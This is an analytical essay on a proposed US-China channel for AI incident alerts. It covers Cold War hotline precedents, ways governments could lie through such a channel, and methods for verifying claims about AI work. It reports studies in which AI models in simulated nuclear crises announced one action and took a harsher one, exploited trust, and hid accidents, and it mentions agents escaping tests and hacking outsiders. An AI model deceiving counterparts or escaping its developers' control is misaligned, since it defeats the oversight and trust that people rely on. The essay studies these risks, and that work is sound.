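The idea of an AI alert system came from the US. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, days before Xi's state visit. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. The White House announced a deal that Friday night, only five days after the proposal, which left hardly enough time to agree on how the system should work.

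### Comparing the official texts

The White House posted its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit just before 11.30 p.m. on 25 September. Xinhua published China's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), about ten hours later. Bessent described the plans again in a speech in New York on 10 November, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from his prepared text.

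| | White House, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September | Bessent, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) | Superintelligence (SI) |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The Shenzhen meeting would advance it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | The following week, in Shenzhen |
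| The line | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | A direct channel for alerts about serious incidents |

The two September texts are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and four days later Trump signed an executive order to replace the older term, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement about names. This makes little practical difference, since both terms refer to the same technology, but within a day of the summit the two governments had published different accounts of what their presidents had agreed.

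Bessent's version matters more because it is narrower. He spoke of "serious" incidents, a qualifier that neither September text uses. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models. If the line is limited to such warnings, it would not obviously cover a case where a government finds an AI system loose in its networks and wants to ask whether it came from the other country. The phrase both governments published in September would easily cover that case.

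Beijing may also care less about the incident channel than Washington does. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, briefed reporters at length after the visit. In his account, published in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the presidents agreed to make good use of "AI dialogue mechanisms" and to work together to prevent misuse of AI. He mentioned the two pandas going to Atlanta, but not the incident channel. One briefing is weak evidence, though, and Wang may have chosen what to mention by what he thought was most newsworthy.

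### Is the channel working?

The US-China channel was probably not open by the middle of November. Bessent said in his speech that the two sides had agreed to establish it, which EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) interpreted as meaning that it was still a plan. A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes still listed the talks themselves as upcoming. That was the day before leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where Trump and Xi were to meet, so that report doesn't show whether the dialogue took place there or whether the line has opened since.

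A delay of seven or eight weeks would not mean much in itself, since the Washington–Moscow hotline opened ten weeks after the two governments signed their memorandum in June 1963. But that memorandum had an annex detailed enough for engineers to start work, specifying even the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The sentence published in September 2026 does not give enough detail to build anything.

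The presidents have also met unusually often, which may make the missing details seem less urgent. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists visits to Beijing in May and Washington in September, and planned meetings in Shenzhen and Miami. Leaders who meet every couple of months can settle a good deal in person, but that doesn't help with an incident on a weekend between summits.

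### What the two governments have not published

No public text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not explain what would count as one, although the earlier American proposal had been about incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness depends on the definition. If every large software failure counts, the people at each end will get so many notices that they stop taking them seriously, but if only catastrophes count, the first notice will come too late to prevent much of the harm.

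They also haven't said who would run it. The United States sent security and diplomatic officials to Geneva, but in 2026 its treasury secretary negotiated the line alongside a trade deal. A finance ministry would be an odd choice to run an emergency line, though the Treasury may only have negotiated it and another agency may take over. The choice matters because a notice about a runaway AI system is useful only if it quickly reaches people who understand it and can act on it.

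EconoTimes also points out that nobody has said what happens after an alert. No published rule requires a reply or sets a deadline for one. The September texts do not mention verifying what a notice says, and American officials have given little sign that they want to. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An official who holds that view seems unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at an American AI company, though Kratsios was not talking about inspections in particular.

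The two armed forces are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The Chinese list of outcomes includes a plan to conclude it "as soon as possible", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments want to speed it up. Nobody has explained how the military memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If an autonomous drone from one navy malfunctioned and rammed a ship from the other, officials on each side might reasonably expect to hear about it through different lines, and lose time watching the wrong one.

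### Borrowing from 1971

Ruhl's 2024 proposal for an AI incidents hotline, which predates the official one by more than two years, is modeled on two Cold War agreements, the 1963 hotline memorandum and the agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. The 1971 agreement is more useful here because it covers questions that the 2026 texts leave open.

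The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline left each government to decide when to use it. In 1971 the two governments agreed on events they had to report to each other. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and the weapon's owner promised to try to make it harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could lead to war, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. They were to use mainly the hotline for urgent messages.

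Equivalents for AI are easy to imagine. A government could promise to report the theft of a dangerous model, an attack on computers that manage military warnings, or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control and could reach foreign networks. It could also announce in advance a test that the other side might mistake for an attack.

The comparison is imperfect because governments own nuclear weapons and generally know how many they have, whereas private companies build most advanced AI systems. A government could be the last to learn of an AI incident and unknowingly break its promise to report it. People can also argue for weeks about whether software misbehaved or did what somebody told it to do. An AI agreement would therefore need a more detailed list of triggers than the 1971 agreement, and a domestic rule requiring companies to tell their own governments first.

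The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has a more modest plan for a voluntary, civilian channel. It would be used only for messages, and those would be limited to technical facts and risks that both countries share. People with Kratsios's worries would find this plan much easier to accept, because neither government would have to agree to obligations, inspectors or a joint response. Limiting messages to technical facts would also keep the staff at each end out of arguments about blame, which they would have no authority to settle.

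In a voluntary scheme, the recipient could learn very little from silence, since it might mean that nothing had happened or that the other side had decided not to report it. Under an agreement like the one of 1971, a government that hides a serious incident breaks a promise, and its rival can hold that against it later. IAPS's voluntary version is probably the right place to start, because a binding one could take years to negotiate. But unless both sides agree on at least a short list of events to report, it would be difficult to tell afterwards whether the channel had failed.

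### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the wrong building. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him until a week later.

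On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who would not take their calls, and China held the crew for 11 days.

The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own in 2008. But on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

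In these three cases, the line failed because one side would not talk, not because anyone lied on it. This suggests that silence has so far been a more common problem than deception, but three cases are too few to prove it, and a successful lie might still be secret.

We can guess at the reasons for the silence. Chinese officials may not be free to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position, and refusing a call is an easy way to show anger. China could also wait without much risk, because the embassy had already been bombed, the American crew was already on Hainan and the balloon was already in the sea. A conversation a few days later would be nearly as useful. If an AI system were copying itself from one network to the next, the same delay could be disastrous.

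An AI channel would also need to carry incident notices, which are supposed to tell the other side something it doesn't yet know, quite possibly something embarrassing. None of those three calls did this, because both governments already knew about the bombing, the collision and the balloon, and the calls were meant to manage the consequences. One encouraging precedent is from September 2024, when China test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and the Pentagon confirmed that Beijing had given it some advance warning. But it is much easier to announce an expected success that everyone is about to see than to admit an accident.

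Some of the silence may be avoidable. In 1999 and 2023 a president or a minister had to take the call, and doing so was itself a political act. The two governments could instead have a technical duty officer confirm within minutes that a notice had arrived and pass it to the engineers who needed it, while the leaders took as long as they liked to reply. That would be easier to arrange on a civilian line like the one IAPS proposes than between defence ministries, because Beijing has repeatedly suspended military contacts to show displeasure.

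## Would an AI incident channel invite the same misuse?

A government could lie through an AI incident channel much as Khrushchev lied through Bolshakov. The closest equivalent would be denying that it was secretly training or using a dangerous AI system. But it may be more tempted to tell the other side that a deliberate attack was an accident. That claim would be believable because AI systems do sometimes escape their developers' control, and it would look just like the honest notices the channel exists to carry.

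*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, describes the IAPS plan for a voluntary civilian line but does not discuss deliberate lying. Other writers on the subject mostly worry that nobody will answer or that private companies are not taking part. The comparison with 1962 is therefore an inference from the older cases, and there are no public messages from an AI channel to test it against.

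### Calling an attack an accident

In a hypothetical case, a government's intelligence agency uses AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into the computers of several foreign ports and copy their shipping records. When the ports notice, the government falsely reports through the incident channel that an experimental system has escaped from a company's test, and asks the ports to keep their machines running while engineers trace it.

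The sender avoids retaliation, keeps its access for a few more days, and may learn from the reply how much the ports have discovered. The recipient might leave the machines running, hand over its records of the break-in, or tell its investigators to stop.

Such a notice would be easier to believe now than a few years ago. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says that agents went rogue that summer and hacked outsiders during security tests. Deliberate operations can leave similar traces. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of a Chinese espionage campaign, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). China, for its part, has objected to reported Pentagon plans for AI tools that would scout Chinese infrastructure for possible attacks,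 according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026).

Karson and Koh would exclude from the channel any incident that is clearly hostile and has been traced to a state. That is sensible, but it means that a government that uses the channel implies that nobody ordered the attack. The nearest precedent is Kargil in 1999, when Pakistan passed its soldiers off as local militants. India could see the intrusion, so the lie was about who was responsible for it.

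This lie would have a downside for the sender, because a government that claims an accident is admitting that it, or one of its companies, lost control of a dangerous system. The other side might demand an explanation, compensation or the company's name.

### Denying a dangerous project

Suppose a government is training a model to find weaknesses in foreign power grids. Its rival notices large chip purchases and asks about them through the channel. An official who has never heard of the project replies that the country is not training any such model.

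The sender gains time to finish the model, and the rival might put off protecting its grid or looking for better evidence. This misuse is the most like 1962, because an unwitting messenger carries a false assurance about a secret project, and the lie has to last only until the project is ready. The sender could also choose words it could defend later. Khrushchev used "offensive" this way, and a government today could say it had not "deployed" a model it was only testing.

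An incident channel is poorly suited to this lie, though, because it exists to report events. A government that didn't want to discuss its training projects could decline to answer without breaking any rule.

Governments already argue in public about secret AI work, and the arguments are hard to settle because satellites can't show what a government knows. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model, and said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

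### Raising a false alarm

A sender could also try to frighten the recipient. For example, a government whose AI companies have fallen behind could warn its rival that a new training method produces models that resist shutdown, and propose that both countries stop using the method for a month. It could then keep using the method in secret.

The warning would not have to be very believable. If, for example, a month's pause would do the recipient 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real danger would do 50, pausing is the better choice when the warning has more than a 2 per cent chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but in general, the worse the danger the sender describes, the less the recipient has to believe the warning before pausing makes sense.

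Khrushchev did something a little like this in July 1962, when he asked Kennedy through Bolshakov to stop the flights over Soviet ships. He, too, wanted the other side to give up something useful, and the reason he gave was probably not his main one.

In Washington today, officials seem more likely to make the opposite mistake and ignore a real warning. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes how prominent Americans dismiss calls to slow AI development as manipulation by China or by groups at home. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the absence of similar campaigners in China showed that the American campaign was manufactured. President Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Officials who think this way would probably disbelieve any warning from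 Beijing, whether true or false.

### Asking questions to learn what a rival can do

A government can misuse the channel without stating anything false. In a last hypothetical case, a government reports that AI-written malware has hit its hospitals, and asks which of its rival's models could have produced the code, how the rival's AI companies' safeguards work and how quickly their monitoring would detect such misuse. Any investigator might want to know these things, but the answers would also show a military planner what the rival's models can do and which attacks its companies would miss.

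The United States and China have strong reasons to be curious about each other's models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found previously unknown software flaws in spring 2026. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. By July, the American government was restricting a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

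Karson and Koh rule out exchanging intelligence through the channel, but technical facts about an incident often are intelligence. A description of how an agent got out of a test environment helps foreign engineers block it and foreign spies understand the model. A country asked for such details might reveal too much, or become so wary that it withholds details the other side needs in a real emergency.

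### Why AI work is easier to hide than missiles

| | Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | AI systems now |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Ships, convoys and launch sites | Data centres, but not what their computers are doing |
| Who knows first | A few military planners | Often a private company |
| How long a lie has to last | Weeks | Perhaps hours for an attack, months for a training project |
| Innocent explanation | The weapons are for defence | The system malfunctioned, or somebody stole or misused it |
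| Where the recipient can look | Territory it has to fly over | Its own computers after an attack, but not its rival's |

Aerial photographs could settle the argument about Cuba because a missile site has a recognisable shape, but a data centre training a medical model looks the same from above as one training a hacking tool. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that the complexity and opacity of AI make intentions hard to verify and risks hard to assess, so governments fear strategic miscalculation as well as technical accidents. That opacity also raises the chance that a lie will go undetected.

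AI may also leave less time to check. About five weeks passed between the arrival of the first missiles in Cuba and the flight that found them, and Kennedy then had several days to consider his response in secret. AI agents can move through a network much faster than that. A false claim of accident might have to be believed for only an afternoon, because disproving it the next morning could be too late to prevent the theft. Existing lines are too slow for incidents that move this fast. Karson and Koh note that the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

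Some differences from nuclear crises help the recipient detect deception. After an attack, it has evidence on its own machines. Large training projects also involve many engineers, and some of them talk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees have been coming forward with accounts of worrying behaviour by the company's models. A company with hundreds of staff would find it hard to hide a dangerous project for long, though a military laboratory might keep one secret for longer.

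### When a company knows more than its government

The Soviet leadership deliberately kept Dobrynin ignorant. An official on an AI channel could be just as ignorant without anyone intending it, because the company that runs a system is usually the first to learn what it has done.

CNAS warns that companies may not report to the authorities every incident they identify. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in the week after it happened (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). If Beijing had asked about the break-in before then and OpenAI had not yet told Washington, an American official could have denied in good faith that it had happened.

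Companies have their own reasons to hide or play down an incident, such as fear of lawsuits or of alarming investors. A government that unknowingly repeats a company's false account isn't deceiving anybody, but the recipient can't easily tell this from a deliberate lie. India faced the same problem in 1999, when it had to work out whether Nawaz Sharif was lying or his army had misled him.

A government could also keep the channel's staff ignorant of a secret project, let them pass on a company's denial, and blame the company if the truth came out. This is speculation, but the staff would believe the denial, as Dobrynin believed his.

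Karson and Koh accept that governments know too little about incidents in their own countries and that this could cause confusion, but they think waiting for better reporting systems would take too long. They suggest that the State Department could run the American end, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, a government office, already has agreements to test leading companies' models before release, so its staff could at least question a company's account before passing it on. Lim and Kok still consider the absence of private companies a gap in the official proposal.

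AI tools can also produce a falsehood that no person intended. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) summarises a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and the resulting report wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and their aircraft were in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake. Feng writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but the reporting is CNN's. If Washington had used a crisis line to accuse Beijing of shipping the parts, the American officials would have believed the accusation.

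### The case that the risk is small

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities. Xiao, who works at the same research centre, points out that Chinese officials tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western officials expect cooperation to build trust. She still recommends exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, because this could make miscalculation less likely even if trust never developed.

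Shared danger is a good reason to expect honest notices about some incidents. If criminals steal a model that can attack banks anywhere, the country that lost it will want other governments to recognise and block it. A government would usually gain little by inventing such a theft.

A liar also has less to gain from a narrow channel. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US–China talks on AI to cover only technical risks that both countries recognise, with no bargaining, so neither government would adopt a safety measure or relax an export control in return for something the other did. Their proposal is mainly about regular meetings of experts, but the same rule would be useful on an incident line. A false warning is much less valuable to the sender if warnings never oblige the recipient to pause its own work.

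Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. After 50 ordinary notices, a recipient would know how much detail the other government usually gives, how quickly it corrects mistakes and how often its own companies mislead it. An unusually vague notice would then stand out. Routine use protects less well against a government that saves its lie for a large incident.

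A government could also lie through an ambassador or an ordinary telephone call, so refusing to set up an incident channel would prevent few lies and would slow down true warnings.

Given these arguments, most of the misuse looks manageable. Narrow rules could keep out assurances about secret projects, demands for a pause and many attempts to extract details. They would do much less to stop false claims of accident, because a narrow technical channel is meant for reporting accidents.

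### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials may come to use AI models to draft messages for a crisis channel, or to judge the messages they receive. Several researchers have studied what models do when they can announce one thing and do another. The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

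On every turn, each model first assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but did not show the models these numbers. Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other.

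| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Claude's honesty seemed to depend on the stakes. Its mildest actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its most extreme ones went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later, which is what the theory of a patient deceiver would predict.

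The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Near the bottom of the ladder, most steps are 10 points apart, so a model could act five steps more harshly than it announced and still count as honest. Near the top, most steps are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. This spacing probably explains some of the apparent change in Claude's honesty.

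Payne's most dramatic example of deception has a different problem, because the mismatch between what GPT-5.2 announced and what happened was a simulated accident. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes and chose exactly that campaign. The simulation sometimes made an action harsher at random, to imitate accidents, and here it turned the campaign into an all-out nuclear attack. The attack still surprised the opponent, Gemini, which had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2's threats as bluffs.

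Payne is also unclear about when the models saw each other's announcements. He describes the announcements in one appendix as a way to communicate before acting, but in the next he writes that a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn. If the second description is right, a false announcement could only affect what the opponent expected later, because it arrived too late to mislead the opponent about the move it described.

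GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without one, mostly because it held back while they escalated. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne set the games with deadlines in different scenarios, so he can't be sure that the deadline alone made the difference. But opponents that took GPT-5.2's past restraint as a sign it would stay restrained made much the same mistake as the American analysts who trusted Khrushchev's caution in September 1962.

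The simulated accidents are the part of the study most relevant to an incident channel. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the model whose action the accident had changed knew that the result was unintended. The instructions prompted that model to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident. In one game Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. If governments behaved like this, an incident channel would fail even if nobody lied on it.

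However, the game gave the models little reason to communicate, because one side's gain was the other's loss, but two governments facing a runaway AI system would share at least one interest.

### Newer experiments and their limits

Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest later test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to choose from a short list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and threatened to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. In Payne's tournament, models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games.

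These results are closer than they look. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each on average, and a game counted if it included even one nuclear strike. If the models had chosen a strike in only 2 per cent of decisions, nearly half of the games would have included one. Differences in set-up probably explain the rest of the gap, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent, while Jensen's were giving advice on a single question.

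Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not others. An official who asked such a model how to word a crisis message might therefore get quite different advice by asking again. But the benchmark can't show how models would use a back channel, because its options did not include private signalling.

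Two other experiments tested promises more directly. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared about 18,700 declarations by AI agents with what the agents then did. When the rules permitted lying, the agents bluffed more, and more often announced one target and attacked another. They almost never promised peace and then attacked, which is the lie most like Khrushchev's. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a war game and exchanged many diplomatic offers, but they hardly ever trusted each other.

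Instructions can encourage this kind of suspicion. The prompt used in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes messages as tools for influencing behaviour and warns each model that its counterpart may not do what it promises. A model that lies or doubts its counterpart under such a prompt may just be following it. Models may also behave differently in a game than in a real situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented the decision about a nuclear strike as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

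Drawing conclusions about governments is riskier still. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between AI models provide evidence about the models and not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Official statements may add to this by exaggerating how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* directly compared how 107 national security experts and several models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts.

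None of these experiments had a model draft an incident notice for an official to approve, or tested whether the official on the other side would believe it. Exercises with human players could do this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Organisers could add a notice from the Chinese government, make it true in some runs and false in others, and record how often the players believed it.

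## Which claims made through an AI channel could be verified?

Suppose one government tells another that an AI model escaped from a company's data centre, that the company has shut it down, and that nobody ordered the escape. The recipient needs to know whether the notice came from that government, whether the model is shut down, and whether the escape was an accident. Well-tested technology can confirm within minutes where a message came from. Evidence about buildings, electricity and chips can confirm some of the facts, but much of it depends on the sender's cooperation. Working out the cause can take weeks, and a rival government might reasonably reject the result.

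### Checking who sent the message

In mid-June 2025 an impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under a display name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor used AI to pose as Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July (Fortune, 2025).

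Signal's encryption was no protection, because it stops outsiders from reading a conversation but doesn't verify the identities of the people in it. Recognizing someone's voice is no longer strong evidence of identity either.

The simplest defence against impersonation is to end the conversation and call the supposed sender back on a number already in the ministry's directory, never on one that came with the message. An impostor usually can't answer the telephone in the real sender's office. The call takes a few minutes, but it fails if the impostor controls the real telephone or if nobody picks up, which has been the usual problem between Washington and Beijing.

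A standing channel can also use digital signatures. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key in advance, ideally by hand. The sender's software combines the secret key with the text to produce a signature, and the recipient's software uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If anybody changes a word, the check fails. Even an AI system that imitates a voice perfectly can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

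However, a valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the key signed the message. That could be a disloyal official, or an AI agent that had broken into the right computer, which is the kind of break-in the line is meant to report. The terminals should therefore stay off ordinary government networks, and a duty officer should confirm any serious notice by voice. Even then, the recipient would know only who sent the message, not whether it was true. The denials that the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, made in September 1962 were authentic but false.

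### What satellites and power records can show

A government can check some facts about a rival's AI work with national technical means (its own satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and signals interception). Satellites don't need the other side's permission. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a smaller number of newer chips with the same total computing power.

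At 10 megawatts, a data centre's cooling equipment reveals what the site is, because it is far larger than an ordinary building of that size would need. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

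Electricity use gives a rough idea of what a computing site is doing, because a large training run draws a great deal of power steadily for weeks. But climate simulations and financial modelling can look much the same, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would mistake them for AI training. The recipient would also need the sender's help to see utility records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

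### Counting chips

A chip registry would record where every advanced AI chip is, starting at the factory. Very few companies can make such chips, which makes a registry more practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them, and three firms make the special memory they use. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* suggested tracking chips this way, and most later proposals include some version of it.

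A new registry would miss the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was not meant to include every site, covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

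A reliable count of chips would let an inspector work out the largest training run a site could have completed. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, so 10,000 of them could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. Training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of the maximum, which would give about 10²⁵. If a government reported a run of 10²⁴ operations at that site, an inspector could not show from the count alone that it was lying, but a claim that the site was too small for a run of 10²⁵ would be false.

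### Checking what the chips did

Shavit also proposed a way to check how a company had used its chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The company would keep a record of the training code, the data and the order in which it used them. An inspector could then pick a few stretches of the training run at random, repeat the calculations from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the results matched.

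Inspectors can save computing power by repeating only a random sample of a run. Suppose a company divides the record of a run into 1,000 equal stretches and has falsified 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 stretches has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one, and needs only about 6 per cent of the original run's computing power. But if the company has falsified just one stretch, the chance of finding it is only 6 per cent.

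The method has practical problems too. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheat could try to hide inside them. Inspectors also need a computer that both governments trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such computers among the tasks still to do, along with tests for code and data designed to fool the inspectors.

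Hardware attestation would get some of the same evidence from the chips themselves. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with that key, so an inspector can tell approved software from an altered version. Companies already use similar features for cybersecurity, but they trust their suppliers. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip designed in the United States, and someone there might have built in a way to forge the signature. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

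*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of the chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and the code changes if anyone alters the data. If a company had fingerprinted its traffic before an incident, it could later show investigators part of that traffic, and they could check that it was unaltered. That could help establish what an escaped model sent out, as long as the model left through the monitored link.

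In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described six main ways to check large AI projects: security features in chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They thought the last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still found unsolved problems.

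*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is one of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Like most of the others, it combines inspectors, satellites and a chip registry, and it also includes cameras, whistleblower protection and cryptographic proof of what a company trained. Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site. The United States and China have not announced any such inspections, so for now each country would have to rely on what it can see from outside and what the other chooses to show it.

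| Claim | Best evidence | Sender's help needed? | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large data centre stands here | Satellite images of its cooling equipment | No | Works now above about 10 megawatts |
| The site is using less power | Meters or utility records | Usually | Works now, but can't identify the kind of work |
| The site has this many chips | Inspectors' count, checked against a registry | Yes | Inspectors could count now; the registry is a proposal |
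| The training run was this large | Repeated samples of the training record | Yes | Needs more research |
| The run has stopped | Inspectors watching chips that are switched off | Yes | Possible now if the sender agrees |
| This model caused the incident | Activity records and a saved copy of the model | Yes, apart from the victim's own records | Depends on an investigation each time |

### A government says it has halted a training run

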